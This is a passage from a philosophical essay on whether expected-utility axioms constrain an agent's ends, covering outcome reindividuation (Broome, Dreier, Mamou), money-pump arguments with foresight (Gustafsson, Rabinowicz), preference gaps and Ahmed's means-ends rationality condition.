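No argument from these axioms alone can favour an end over its opposite. If a consistent agent prefers X to Y, reversing all her preferences leaves her consistent, but she now prefers Y to X. Any supposed proof from the axioms that every consistent agent prefers X to Y must therefore contain a mistake. An argument for preferring X would need an additional premise about what the outcomes are or what the agent cares about.

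An agent who is indifferent between all outcomes also satisfies the axioms. Her utility function assigns the same number to every outcome. She ranks every pair as equal, her indifference is transitive, Continuity never applies because she has no strict preferences, and mixing lotteries leaves her indifferent. So the axioms do not require anyone to prefer any outcome to another. Someone with inconsistent preferences could satisfy them by becoming indifferent between all outcomes.

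The axioms are less neutral about how an agent cares. The woman who gives truthfulness absolute priority over comfort has to give up that priority, as would someone with the opposite priority. The person who thinks pyramids and pandas can't be compared has to compare them. These people lose something that matters to them, even though each may still rank the same outcome first.

### Maurice's holiday

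Broome suspects that a moderate Humean cannot exclude even this much. He imagines Maurice, whose reasons Filipović sets out. Cities bore Maurice, so he prefers staying at home (H) to visiting Rome (R). Mountaineering frightens him, so he prefers Rome to mountaineering (M). But he would feel like a coward if he stayed at home when he could have gone mountaineering, so he prefers mountaineering to home. (Choosing Rome over the mountains seems to him cultured, not cowardly.) His preferences form a cycle:

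H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H

Maurice can reply that "home" covers two different outcomes. One is staying at home after turning down Rome (Hᵣ), which is pleasant. The other is staying at home after turning down the mountains (Hₘ), which is shameful. His preferences are then

Hᵣ ≻ R ≻ M ≻ Hₘ

and the cycle has gone. Philosophers call this move *reindividuation*.

But anyone can redescribe their options this way. Filipović imagines Herb, who is choosing between shares in Fiat (F), Renault (R) and Volkswagen (V) and wants only a higher return. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. His best explanation is that he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is the alternative and likes it when Renault is. If he splits "Fiat" into two options according to the alternative he turned down, he gets Fᵣ ≻ R ≻ V ≻ Fᵥ, which is transitive, like Maurice's list.

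The same method makes every pattern of choices between pairs permissible. Suppose the description of each of the ten outcomes also includes the alternative the agent rejects in choosing it. The 45 pairs then contain 90 different outcomes, each of which appears in only one pair. Transitivity applies only when two preferences share an outcome, and no two of these preferences do. All 35 trillion patterns are therefore permissible, compared with only 3,628,800 before.

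In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper describes another way the requirement can end up ruling nothing out. An observer has to make her comparisons one after another, so if the agent's choices seem to go in a circle, a charitable observer can always suppose that his tastes changed along the way, perhaps because he learned something.

### Why some splitting is legitimate

Forbidding splitting, the simplest response, would condemn people who have done nothing wrong. In an example by the economist Amartya Sen, which Mamou retells, a guest chooses one of two desserts and leaves the other for the host. Offered an orange or a big apple, the guest takes the big apple. Offered an orange or a small apple, the guest takes the orange. Offered a big apple or a small one, the guest politely takes the small one. These choices form a cycle if the options are described only by the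 fruit.

The guest is not confused, though, because eating a big apple while a friend has an orange is a different outcome from eating it while she is left with the small apple. If we count these as separate outcomes, the guest's ranking from best to worst is the big apple taken politely, the orange, the small apple, and the big apple taken rudely.

The mother with the treat also no longer violates Independence once we split the outcomes. For her, "Ben gets the treat because he won a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Ben gets the treat because his mother favoured him". *Why MEU?* recommends first checking whether the description of the outcomes includes everything that matters to the agent.

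So a moderate Humean needs a rule that lets the polite guest through and stops Herb.

### Broome's two remedies

Broome offers two remedies, both based on what he calls a justifier, a difference between outcomes that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The *principle of individuation* treats outcomes as different only if they differ by a justifier. Alternatively, *rational requirements of indifference* let agents divide outcomes as finely as they like but require them to be indifferent between any two that do not differ by a justifier. Filipović reports that Broome regards the two remedies as essentially the same condition.

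Either of them rules out Herb's preferences. If it makes no rational difference which company he turned down, then Fᵣ and Fᵥ are either the same outcome or two outcomes between which he must be indifferent. Either way, his preferences are cyclic again. Maurice's case depends on a question of value. Broome thinks that if it really is cowardly to stay at home after refusing the mountains, Maurice has a justifier and may keep his preferences.

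Broome thinks a moderate Humean can use neither remedy, because each rules out a particular preference. Saying that Herb may not prefer Fᵣ to Fᵥ forbids that preference whatever else Herb wants, but a moderate Humean is supposed to permit any preference that is consistent with the rest. She could let agents split outcomes freely and apply Transitivity to the results. Transitivity would then never conflict with an actual choice, since nobody can choose between Fᵣ and Fᵥ. Broome calls a preference *practical* if the agent could really choose between the options, and he concludes that she has to permit any pattern of practical preferences. In a passage that Mamou quotes, he says that she "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

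His own solution requires someone to decide what counts as a justifier. Filipović takes up a worry of the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez and gives Maurice a different reason for his cycle. If Maurice stayed at home, he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly watching them on television after refusing to climb one. If feeling silly is a justifier, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred of buying a Fiat over a Volkswagen isn't, because both are unpleasant feelings about a rejected alternative. To know whether the feeling makes the outcome worse, we would have to know whether Maurice may rationally treat the outcomes as different, which was the original question.

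This is a serious difficulty for Broome, but it doesn't help the moderate Humean. Even if nobody can say which differences matter, she still has to explain what is wrong with Herb.

### Dreier's question

Dreier defends Humeanism in *Rational preference* (1996). According to Mamou, Dreier would ask Maurice whether the reason he prefers mountaineering to home is that he cares about what he would be turning down. If Maurice had not noticed the cycle, or had noticed it but did not care about the difference between the two ways of staying at home, his preferences are irrational. If he does care, he should also prefer Hᵣ, staying at home without having refused the mountains, to going mountaineering.

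Transitivity already requires that preference, since Maurice ranks Hᵣ above Rome and Rome above mountaineering. So the axiom does constrain him once it covers all his preferences. His defence works only if he has the attitudes it attributes to him, and whether he does is a matter of psychological fact. If Herb really cares only about return, he lacks such attitudes and would be indifferent between Fᵣ and Fᵥ. His preferences would then be inconsistent by his own standard, without any outside judgment about which differences ought to matter.

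It might seem that no evidence could bear on this preference, because nobody who has been offered the mountains can stay at home without refusing them. But a friend could ask Maurice which of two invitations he would like, one to choose between Rome and home or one to choose between the mountains and home. He expects to stay at home if he gets the Rome invitation and to climb if he gets the other, so his answer indicates how he ranks Hᵣ against mountaineering. (If he thinks it cowardly even to avoid the mountain invitation, the friend will need a subtler question.)

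Mamou raises two counterexamples. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice for other reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more. But going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick, so in that choice she stays. She seems as reasonable as Maurice, but she fails Dreier's test because she prefers the mountains to Hᵣ. Alanis is like Mauricette except that she prefers Hᵣ to the mountains, because avoiding homesickness in Rome is such a relief. She passes the test, but her feeling about Rome explains her cycle, rather than anything about refusing the mountains.

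Mauricette's case shows that Dreier has to ask his question about the outcome that the agent actually splits. Mauricette splits Rome. She ranks Rome chosen over the mountains first, then the mountains, then home, then Rome chosen over home. This ranking is transitive, and Dreier can ask whether she prefers Rome chosen over the mountains to home. Alanis is a weaker counterexample. Her preferences are as reasonable as Mauricette's, so the test gives the right verdict on her, though it does not explain why the verdict is right.

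Mamou expects Dreier to reply that agents should test all such comparisons, and he thinks this would demand too much of them. He has a point, since ten options produce 90 split outcomes and 4,005 pairs of those outcomes, and the agent can choose directly in only 45 of the pairs. But Completeness already requires her to rank every pair of outcomes, including those she will never face, so the objection applies to the axioms as much as to Dreier. In practice, a single reason, such as a dislike of cowardice, will settle many of these comparisons at once.

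Dreier's reply therefore succeeds against the charge that Transitivity excludes nothing, provided that preferences are states of mind and not just patterns of choice. But it means that a critic can rarely show from the outside that someone has violated Transitivity. If Herb sincerely insists that he cares, for its own sake, about the company he rejects, Dreier has to accept that he has not violated it. Broome would call that absurd. A Humean could answer that Herb no longer cares only about his return, and that an end can be odd without being irrational.

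### Who decides what the outcomes are?

Mamou prefers a different defence. He argues that decision theorists always assume their description of a choice includes everything the agent cares about. Textbook descriptions of bets on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn, for example, list only sums of money, on the assumption that the gambler does not enjoy some colours more than others. Maurice may say that the list of options with one "home" is complete, or that the list with two is, but not both. His preferences are intransitive, and therefore irrational, if the shorter list is complete, but they are fine if the longer one is.

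Decision theory does not determine which list is right. Mamou thinks moderate Humeanism doesn't either, because it is a claim about preferences over outcomes that have already been described. It implies nothing about whether splitting should be limited, so Broome is wrong to say that it must reject such limits. Mamou wants a separate theory of representation to settle how an agent should describe a choice before applying decision theory to it.

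Mamou also considers whether a more flexible decision theory would remove the problem. In Richard Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of staying at home is the average of the ways it could turn out, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose Maurice values home without cowardice at 10, Rome at 7, mountaineering at 5, and home with cowardice at 2. If he thinks staying at home has an even chance of being cowardly, home is worth 6, between Rome and mountaineering, and his preferences have no cycle. When he learns that the alternative is Rome, the chance of cowardice falls to 0, so home is worth 10 and he stays. When he learns that the alternative is mountaineering, the chance rises to 1, so home is worth 2 and he goes to the mountains. He still prefers Rome to mountaineering, so the theory accounts for all three of his choices. But it does not determine whether Maurice was evaluating plain "home"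 or something more specific, and Mamou concludes that a theory of representation would be just as useful there.

His defence shows that Broome cannot refute the moderate Humean with the formal theory alone, but it does less to show that her position is safe. Mamou concedes that an anti-Humean could bring the same objection against the theory of representation, and it is hard to see how that theory could avoid the choice between Broome's view and Dreier's. If it lets agents count any difference they sincerely care about, it amounts to Dreier's view. If it rules out some of those differences, it implies that some particular preferences are irrational, as Broome's view does.

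Filipović thinks that Broome, Dreier and Mamou all fail. He suggests that philosophers stop splitting outcomes and accept that Transitivity binds agents only in some domains. Maurice's cyclic preferences would then presumably be permissible, but those of an investor who cares only about returns would not. But someone would have to say where Transitivity applies, and a Humean would again have to do so without judging what is worth caring about.

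If Broome is right that there are rational requirements of indifference, they depart from Humeanism, because Herb would be irrational to care about a certain difference. But these requirements would not favour an end over its opposite. An agent who is indifferent between two outcomes remains indifferent if all her preferences are reversed. So someone who satisfies every such requirement and wants the world to survive would still satisfy them if all her preferences were reversed and she wanted it destroyed.

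## Money pumps as arguments against inconsistent preferences

Money pumps offer someone whose preferences violate an axiom a reason to care about the violation. The dealer's three swaps cost the stamp collector thirty cents, and she minds losing the money even if she has never heard of Transitivity.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) retells a 1955 example with more sympathetic preferences. A dean offers a new academic three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The academic chooses by rank when two salaries are close, so she prefers A to B and B to C. But an extra $1,000 matters more to her than rank, so she prefers C to A. The dean charges her $20 for each change of contract. She starts with A, switches to C, then to B, then back to A, and has lost $60.

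A money pump has to take something the agent already values, but it need not be money. If she didn't care about money, giving it away would not be irrational. The dean could have charged her office space instead. Gustafsson uses the term *souring* for an outcome that is just like another except worse in some respect the agent cares about, and writes A⁻ for a souring of A.

A related argument, the Dutch book, shows that someone whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. *There are no coherence theorems* points out that Dutch books constrain only what people believe, so they cannot replace money pumps as arguments against inconsistent preferences.

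### Seeing the loss in advance

Anyone can lose money to a person who knows more than she does, so the dean's scheme reveals a fault in the academic's preferences only if she knows in advance what he will offer. But then she can reason backwards from the last offer (*backward induction*). If she takes B, she will pay to return to A, her original contract, and end up $60 poorer. She would rather stop at C, so she makes the first change and refuses the second, having paid $20 for a contract she prefers to A.

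*Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz 2000) describes a pump that foresight does not stop, because the exploiter keeps offering trades after the agent refuses. Rabinowicz had argued five years earlier that foresight protects people with cyclic preferences.

Suppose the dealer calls on the stamp collector on three mornings. Each time, he offers to exchange whatever stamp she holds for the one she prefers to it, at a price of one cent. (In Gustafsson's version only the last trade costs anything, but the reasoning is the same.) She prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and a few cents make no difference to these preferences. On the third morning she will accept whatever she holds, because no further offers are coming. She can now work out the earlier mornings:

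| Morning | Stamp she holds | Result if she accepts | Result if she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | C, after accepting on the first | A, minus 3 cents | B, minus 2 cents |
| Second | A, after refusing on the first | B, minus 2 cents | C, minus 1 cent |
| First | A | A, minus 3 cents | B, minus 2 cents |

She prefers the result of accepting in every row, so she accepts all three times and ends with the stamp she started with, three cents poorer. She could have kept the stamp and the three cents by refusing each time, but she knows on the first morning that she would not go on refusing.

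Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, object that backward induction implausibly assumes that an agent would stay rational, and keep trusting her own rationality, even after an irrational choice. Suppose the collector thinks that if she foolishly accepted on the first morning, she would foolishly refuse on the other two. Accepting would then leave her with C and refusing would lead to B, so she refuses. She ends up with B, and the dealer gets his two cents only by giving her a different stamp.

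Their own pump avoids this problem. The dealer first offers to go away for one cent. If she refuses, he offers her B for A, and if she refuses that, C for A. These swaps are free, and accepting any offer ends the dealing. She would take C at the last offer, so at the one before it she would take B, which she prefers to C. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to B, and she prefers A minus a cent to B. So she pays the cent to avoid being offered swaps she would accept.

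This time she does not have to predict what she would do after a mistake. Suppose she could reach the offer of C without making a mistake. She would still trust her own reasoning, so when she turned down B she would have known that she was heading for C, which she likes less. Turning down B would therefore have been a mistake, which contradicts the supposition. The same reasoning shows that refusing to pay the cent is a mistake. *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* describes another case in which foresight leads to a self-defeating result without the disputed assumption. Gustafsson adds that if small changes in price don't alter the collector's preferences, the dealer can extend his scheme until she pays over a million dollars to keep A.

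### What the argument assumes

Philosophers have questioned each of the main assumptions:

- **The agent reasons backwards from her last choice.** Edward McClennen thinks that she does better by keeping to a plan, and *Rational choice* denies that rationality demands this kind of foresight.
- **Only the options still open to her should affect her choice.** McClennen rejects this too, since a plan made earlier can matter to him after the other options have gone.
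- **It is irrational to pay knowingly for something she could have kept for free.** Rabinowicz himself questions whether being exploitable proves that an agent is irrational.
- **A small enough charge leaves her preferences as they were.** Arif Ahmed is among those who reply that the agent might simply prefer not to pay. Gustafsson thinks that if she really prefers A to B, there must be some price she would accept. If she cares only about whole coins, the exploiter can charge her a small chance of losing one.

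The argument also has to apply to people who will never meet such a dealer. Richard Pettigrew objects that an agent may think she is unlikely to meet one. Gustafsson replies that whether she is rational cannot depend on whom she happens to meet, so it is enough that the situation is possible. But an agent who is safe from dealers learns only that she would lose money in other circumstances, and she may not mind that the way the stamp collector minds actually losing three cents.

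### Sticking to a plan

McClennen's alternative is *resolute choice*. The collector decides at the start to refuse every offer, and sticks to that plan even when she would have accepted without it. She keeps A and all her money. Rabinowicz agrees that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but he denies that rationality requires resoluteness, because he thinks rationality applies to actions one at a time.

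That reply may not be enough to save the money pump. If resoluteness is merely permissible, a rational collector can still use it to escape, so Gustafsson argues that she cannot. Suppose she has refused to pay the dealer and has turned down B, and he now offers her C, which she prefers to A. If she refuses while still preferring C, all things considered, she is acting against her own preference for the sake of a plan that no longer serves her ends. If making the plan has changed her preferences, so that she now prefers A to C, then the cycle is gone and the argument has succeeded. Or the plan may have made her unable to accept, like Odysseus tied to the mast. But binding herself would have been an extra option that the dealer never offered her.

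Her best reply is that she cares about keeping to her plans, or about not being exploited. "A, kept as planned" is then a better outcome than plain A, just as staying at home without cowardice was a better outcome for Maurice. Gustafsson answers that it is irrational to care about either for its own sake. His rule for telling outcomes apart is close to Broome's, and he accepts that it goes beyond a purely formal theory of choice.

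A moderate Humean cannot agree with him here, because caring about one's plans for their own sake is a terminal preference. She can use the pump against a collector who cares only about stamps and money, but not against one who also sincerely cares about carrying out her plans. As with Herb and his shares, the answer depends on whether the agent really has the attitude she claims.

### The full set of axioms

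Gustafsson wants to defend all four axioms of expected utility theory with money-pump arguments. He argues for Completeness without assuming any of the others. He then assumes Completeness to argue for Transitivity, both of these to argue for Independence, and all three to argue for Continuity.

Preferences can violate Transitivity without forming a cycle of strict preference. Suppose the collector prefers A to B and B to C, but is indifferent between C and A. The dealer can turn these preferences into a cycle by adding a small charge to A, which makes it a slightly worse option, A⁻. She still prefers A⁻ to B and B to C, but she now prefers C to A⁻. Gustafsson grants that this step may seem to assume some of what he is trying to prove, but he thinks he can answer this worry.

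Gustafsson's case for Continuity is weaker, and he calls it only almost a money pump. Suppose the woman who thinks that no comfort could justify any risk of telling a lie faces an easy life with a one-in-a-billion chance of telling one. An exploiter can charge her the same sum to remove that chance however small it is. She is nearly certain to have paid for something she would have had anyway. But this is not a sure loss, and Gustafsson notes that some preferences that violate only Continuity escape every sure-loss pump. The woman can also reply that avoiding a lie is what she wants her money for. He allows that an infinite difference in how much she cares about the two might justify her paying.

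Some critics think money pumps prove too much, because an endless series of offers could ruin someone who merely prefers more money to less. Each offer raises her winnings, but if she accepts all of them, she must return everything and pay a fee. Gustafsson replies that she can't be rationally required to accept them all. If she expected to accept every later offer, she would see that accepting the first led to a loss, and would refuse it. She will still miss a gain wherever she stops, since she could have had more by accepting one more offer. His defence therefore depends on distinguishing missing a gain, which even a rational agent sometimes can't avoid, from paying for what one already has.

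### Preference gaps

Completeness is harder to defend, because someone who violates it need not have conflicting preferences. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student torn between caring for his mother (A) and fighting for his country (B). The student prefers neither, but he isn't indifferent. If he were indifferent, a small improvement to either option would settle the matter, as a free biscuit might settle a choice between two equally good cafés. But he would be just as torn if his mother offered him a slightly better room. Philosophers call this a *preference gap*, and Gustafsson writes it A ∥ B.

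Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two things when one compares them, so someone can have a preference between two things they have never compared, just as a calculator can produce a sum it has not stored. The student has a gap because they have made the comparison and still have no ranking.

An exploiter might try to pump him by offering B for A and then A⁻ for B, where A⁻ is staying at home with a little less money. Neither swap goes against his preferences, but if he makes both, he is back with his mother and has less money. His preferences also allow him to keep B, so they don't commit him to a loss, and Gustafsson agrees that offering these swaps would be a poor way to make money.

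Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen argued in 2023 that a suitable choice rule protects an agent with gaps from money pumps. One such rule is never to take an option that you rank below something you have already turned down. The student gave up A when he took B, and he prefers A to A⁻, so he refuses A⁻ and keeps B. He has lost no money, and he still has his gap. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues draw on both critics to argue that rational agents need not maximise expected utility. They suggest designing AI systems with locally coherent preferences that no utility function represents.

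Gustafsson objects to rules of this kind because they let past options affect present choices. By the time the student is offered A⁻, he can no longer have A for free, so its loss is a sunk cost. Gustafsson thinks that the irrational step is the first swap, which might lead to A⁻ and can't lead to anything the student prefers to A. A cautious student would therefore refuse it. But caution exposes him to another pump, in which he hears four offers in advance and accepting any of them ends the matter:

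1. Stay at home and pay $1.
2. Stay at home and pay $2.
3. Go and fight.
4. Go and fight, and pay $1.

If he refuses all four offers, he stays at home for free. Working backwards, he sees that he might accept the fourth, because he has a gap in his preferences between fighting at a cost of $1 and staying at home. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave him fighting and $1 poorer, and could not lead to anything he prefers to fighting for free, so he would accept it. At the second offer, he would be choosing between paying $2 to stay at home and fighting for free, and he might do either. Refusing the first offer could therefore cost him $2, and could not lead to anything he prefers to paying $1 to stay at home, so he accepts it and pays the $1.

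The choice rule also defeats this pump. Once he has refused to pay $1 to stay at home, he will not pay $2 to do so, and having refused to fight for free, he will not pay to fight. He can safely refuse the first two offers, and he pays nothing whether he then fights or stays at home.

The dispute therefore depends on whether the rule is legitimate. Gustafsson has a point that the student would make no mistake in abandoning it halfway, since he does not prefer the option it selects. But the student can follow the rule without showing that everyone must. In these cases it never requires him to act against a preference, which makes it easier to defend than the stamp collector's resolve to refuse a stamp she wants. Gustafsson must also say that swapping A for B is irrational even if the student is certain he will keep B. It is hard to see why the student should fear a loss he knows he will not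 suffer. The pump against cycles is therefore considerably stronger than the pump against gaps.

### Which preference should go

Like the stamp collector, the academic can break her cycle by reversing any one of her three preferences, and the pump doesn't determine which. If she may also rank contracts as equal, 13 rankings of the three are transitive, and the dean's scheme works against none of them. The scheme would work just as well against someone with the opposite cycle, who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. Likewise, if the student decides to fill the gap in his preferences, the threat of losing a dollar gives him no reason to rank either his mother or his country above the other.

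It's less clear that the academic's own preferences give her a reason to make any of these changes. She has the same contract as before and $60 less, which she thinks is worse. But she also preferred C minus $20 to A, B minus $40 to C minus $20, and A minus $60 to B minus $40, so by those three preferences each change of contract improved her position. A critic who appeals only to the lost $60 relies on one of her preferences and ignores the other three.

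The critic can reply that the trouble comes from her preferences among the contracts, not her preference for more money. If she stopped caring about money, her preferences among the contracts would still form a cycle, and the dean could take something else she values. Changing one of those preferences would remove the cycle. She can therefore see where the fault lies, provided that she already regards a cycle as a fault.

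Suppose a man thinks a loaf of bread is worth exactly $1 and also exactly $2. He will swap $2 for a loaf and the loaf for $1, and regard both swaps as even. By repeating these swaps or reversing them, he can get from any sum of money to any other without making a swap he minds. A sceptic can argue that, by this standard, all sums are equally good, so he has no more reason to become coherent than to become less so. But hardly anyone who traded like this would look at his empty wallet and think he had lost nothing. If he judges that he is worse off, he trusts his view of the total more than his view of the individual swaps, and the money pump has given him a reason to change that he can recognise. If he considers both and still trusts the swaps, running the pump again won't persuade him.

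## When an agent can be talked out of its preferences

Suppose the man who thinks a loaf is worth both $1 and $2 watches himself lose money and still sees nothing wrong with his swaps. A critic can call him irrational anyway, or she can conclude that he isn't. The economist Itzhak Gilboa takes the second view in *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm* (2014). He calls behavior irrational for a person if she would feel uneasy or embarrassed about it once someone explained the analysis to her, and rational if she would still be comfortable with it. He thinks this test is useful because it shows theorists where teaching might help. People embarrassed by their choices may choose differently next time, while the others will carry on as before.

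The explanation must not rely on new facts, or on reasoning that the person couldn't have done herself. For example, logic alone determines the best way to play chess, but nobody has worked it out, so hardly anyone is embarrassed at not knowing it. Framing effects are different. They occur when rewording the same options changes what people choose. Gilboa has taught many classes in which students showed this effect, and none of them tried to defend their choices. He therefore conjectures that framing effects are irrational for most people.

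He admits that the test has drawbacks. Nobody can apply it just by watching what a person does. Its results may vary with people's education and culture, and with what is at stake. It also favours less clever people, because if two people make the same mistake and only the cleverer one understands the objection, only she counts as irrational.

In *Rational choice*, the philosopher Arif Ahmed starts from Gilboa's idea but looks for a formal condition rather than surveying people's feelings. He wants anyone who violates the condition to be someone who could be argued out of her choices, and anyone who satisfies it to be someone who could not, unless the critic offered something more, such as new information.

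### Choosing a way through a tree

A decision tree shows a series of choices and their possible outcomes. Suppose a diner has to pick a restaurant and then a dish. The first restaurant serves egg, ham and tuna sandwiches, and the second serves ham sandwiches, tuna sandwiches and salad. The tree has one choice point for the restaurant, one for each menu, and four possible outcomes. If the diner would take only the salad from a list of all four dishes but picks the first restaurant, the means she chose prevents her from achieving her end, which is to eat the salad.

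Ahmed represents an agent by a choice function, C, which states what she would be prepared to take at each choice point. She may be prepared to take more than one thing. For any tree T:

- T* is the set of all the outcomes in the tree.
- C(T*) is the set of outcomes she would accept if she could choose directly from T*.
- C*(T) is the set of outcomes she might end up with by following her own choices through the tree.

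Her choice function is rational if, for every tree that anyone could build from the outcomes,

C*(T) ⊆ C(T*)

Wherever her choices lead, the agent ends up with something she would have accepted from everything available at the start. The diner fails this condition because C(T*) contains only the salad and C*(T) contains only sandwiches. The main definition leaves out luck, so what an agent gets depends only on her choices.

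The diner could fix her mistake by picking the other restaurant. Ahmed's wine drinker has a harder problem. Given a choice between any two amounts of wine, she takes the larger. But if she could choose from all the amounts available, she would take exactly one glass. At a party, someone offers her a glass and will offer a second if she accepts the first. If she refuses, she gets none. If she accepts, she then has to choose between one glass and two, and she takes two. Although nobody is stopping her, she can't end up with the one glass she wanted.

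### Who can be argued with

A critic can explain this to the wine drinker without disputing any of her tastes. She would have accepted having just one glass, that option was available, and her own choices kept her from it. Ahmed thinks that she cannot be indifferent to this argument, since it shows that her choices frustrate her own ends. He adds that if she can foresee what she will do, she will want to prevent it. Suppose the host offers before the party to hold her to exactly one glass. The offer adds no new outcome, but she will accept it because she won't stop at one glass otherwise.

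Every agent who violates the condition is open to an argument like this, because there is a decision tree in which she might get something she would have rejected at the start. To make the argument, a critic only has to find that tree and describe it.

No such tree exists for someone who satisfies the condition. Suppose a man will accept one unit of pain for $2, and a second unit for another $2, but would rather have no pain and no money than two units of pain and $4. His preferences form a cycle. Suppose also that, when choosing among all three outcomes, he would accept either one unit and $2 or two units and $4. If someone offers him the two increments in turn, he ends up with one of these. A critic can point out that he prefers another outcome to the one he gets, but he can answer that he was content with his outcome from the start.

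A critic can compare what an agent would choose from one set of options with what she would choose from another, as the wine drinker's case shows. So Hubin's objection to revealed preference does not seem to apply to Ahmed, even though he treats a preference as a disposition to choose.

### How a rule about means limits ends

Ahmed's condition concerns the fit between means and ends, but it also constrains the ends themselves, because some combinations of ends cannot be served by any choice of means. Ahmed defines an agent's ends, or tastes, as what she would choose when picking directly from a list of outcomes, and her means as her choices between branches of a decision tree.

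Suppose someone prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, and would choose only a if offered all three. A dealer lets her take b now or go on to a choice between a and c. If she goes on, she will choose c, so she gets b or c either way and never a. The fault is in her preferences, because she could avoid this only by changing which outcomes she would choose from a given set.

In general, an agent's tastes fail the test if some list of outcomes can be divided into shorter lists, each including something she might take from it but would have rejected from the original. The shorter lists may overlap but must together contain everything on the original list and nothing else. A dealer could then offer her a choice between the shorter lists, and whichever she picked, she might end up with an outcome she would have rejected from the original. Ahmed proves that if no list can be divided this way, some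 choice of means always serves her tastes. At each choice point, at least one branch leads to outcomes she would accept from everything still available, so she can take that branch and do the same at the next choice point.

He compares this test with two familiar principles:

- Alpha: if you would take an option from a menu, you would still take it after other options had gone.
- Beta: if you would take either of two options from a menu, adding further options never makes one of them acceptable and the other not.

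An agent who satisfies both principles chooses as if she ranked the options, possibly with ties. In the table below, "a or b" means she would be willing to take either.

| Choice function | From a, b, c | From a, b | From a, c | From b, c | Alpha | Beta | Passes Ahmed's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | a or b | a | c | b | No | Yes | Yes |
| C2 | a or c | a or b | a or c | c | Yes | No | Yes |
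| C3 | a or b | a | a or c | b | No | No | Yes |
| C4 | a | a | c | b | No | Yes | No |
| C5 | a | a or b | a | b | Yes | No | No |

C1 and C4 contain the same cycle and differ only in what the agent would accept from the full menu, which is only a under C4 but either a or b under C1. An agent with C1 therefore only has to avoid c. She can always do this by taking b when the dealer first offers it, because every tree that contains all three outcomes must offer b somewhere, and she never takes c from a list that includes b.

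C1 is still odd, because the agent would take b when c is available but rejects b in favour of a when c is not. Ahmed compares her to someone who is happy to have ice cream when the menu also offers fruit and cheese, but no longer wants it when the cheese runs out. He grants that the agent's choices are strange but denies that they are irrational, because they never leave her with something she would have rejected from the full menu.

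C2 is easier to sympathise with. In a puzzle by the philosopher Joe Horton, two children are about to be crushed, and a bystander can save one or both by sacrificing his arms. Many people think that he may do nothing (a) or save both (c), but that if he is giving up his arms anyway, he must not save only one (b). If he could not save both, he could permissibly do nothing or save one. An agent willing to do whatever is permissible would therefore violate beta but pass Ahmed's test.

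C5 fails even though its preferences do not form a cycle. The agent wants only a from the full menu, but she might take b from the menu {a, b}. If she is offered a choice between the menus {a, b} and {b, c}, she might end up with b whichever she picks.

### Counting the choice functions that pass

Ahmed does not say how many choice functions satisfy his condition, but with three options we can count them. An agent might accept any of seven combinations from the full menu (one option, two or all three), and any of three from each pair. This makes 7 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 189 choice functions. Which of them pass depends on how much the agent would accept from the full menu:

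- If she would accept all three options, she passes whatever she chooses from the pairs, since she can't end up with anything she would have rejected.
- If she would accept two, she passes unless she might take the rejected option over each of the others. If she might, a dealer can offer her two menus, each pairing the rejected option with one of the others.
- If she would accept only one, she passes only if she strictly prefers it to each of the others.

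| Options accepted from the full menu | Choice functions | Pass Ahmed's test | Come from a ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 27 | 27 | 1 |
| Two | 81 | 45 | 3 |
| One | 81 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 189 | 81 | 13 |

So 81 of the 189 choice functions pass, compared with 13 that come from a ranking (ties allowed). Eight of the 81 contain a cycle of strict preferences.

The condition excludes no pattern of preferences between pairs of options. However many options there are, an agent satisfies it if she would accept any option from any menu of three or more, no matter how she chooses between two.

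But the condition is strict for an agent who would accept exactly one option from every menu. Suppose she chooses x from some menu but would choose y from a shorter menu that still includes x. A dealer can then let her choose between that shorter menu and any of the remaining options individually, and she will never get x. To meet the condition, she must keep choosing x as long as it is available, which means choosing from a strict ranking. The condition therefore gives her the same freedom as Transitivity. People with cyclic preferences can therefore escape Ahmed's argument only by accepting more than one option when the menu is larger.

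Like the axioms, the test doesn't favour any particular end. Nine choice functions pass the test and accept only one option from the full menu. Three of them accept a, three accept b and three accept c.

A small change to the condition would remove most of the latitude. The economist Peter Hammond requires C*(T) to equal C(T*), so an agent's choices must be able to lead to *every* outcome she would have accepted at the start. Only the 13 choice functions that come from rankings can meet this stronger condition. Ahmed objects that nobody needs to care about the difference. Suppose a committee would be happy to appoint any of three candidates, but has to eliminate them in two stages. It first drops the one whose name comes last in the alphabet, then picks between the other two at random. The candidate dropped first can never get the job, so the committee violates Hammond's condition. That may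 be unfair, but the committee always appoints a suitable person, which is all it wanted.

Uncertainty makes Ahmed's own condition stricter. Suppose a woman gets a prize if a coin lands heads and chooses between tea and coffee if it lands tails. She would rather plan to have tea if the prize is a holiday, and coffee if it is a pen. Once the coin lands tails, she faces the same choice in both cases, so whichever drink she would take, she goes against one of her plans. Ahmed concludes that his condition requires something close to Independence, and finds it odd that it requires this but apparently not Transitivity. The argument assumes that tea is the same outcome for her whichever prize she has just missed. If missing a holiday makes her want comforting, she can split the outcomes as Maurice did.

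### Against reasoning backwards

If cyclic preferences are sometimes rational, something must be wrong with the money pumps that are supposed to exploit them. Rabinowicz's pump takes three cents from the stamp collector, but Ahmed replies that she loses the money only when she combines her preferences among stamps with backward induction, and he asks why she should reason that way.

At each step of backward induction, she compares two outcomes as if they were the only ones possible. Ahmed suggests that she instead ask which outcomes she would accept of all those still possible. On the first morning, these are A for free, C minus one cent, B minus two cents and A minus three cents. Suppose she would accept any of them except the last. She can see that trading at once might leave her with A minus three cents, while refusing will lead to C minus one cent or B minus two. So she refuses. She later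 pays the dealer a cent or two, but she gets a different stamp at a price she was willing to pay.

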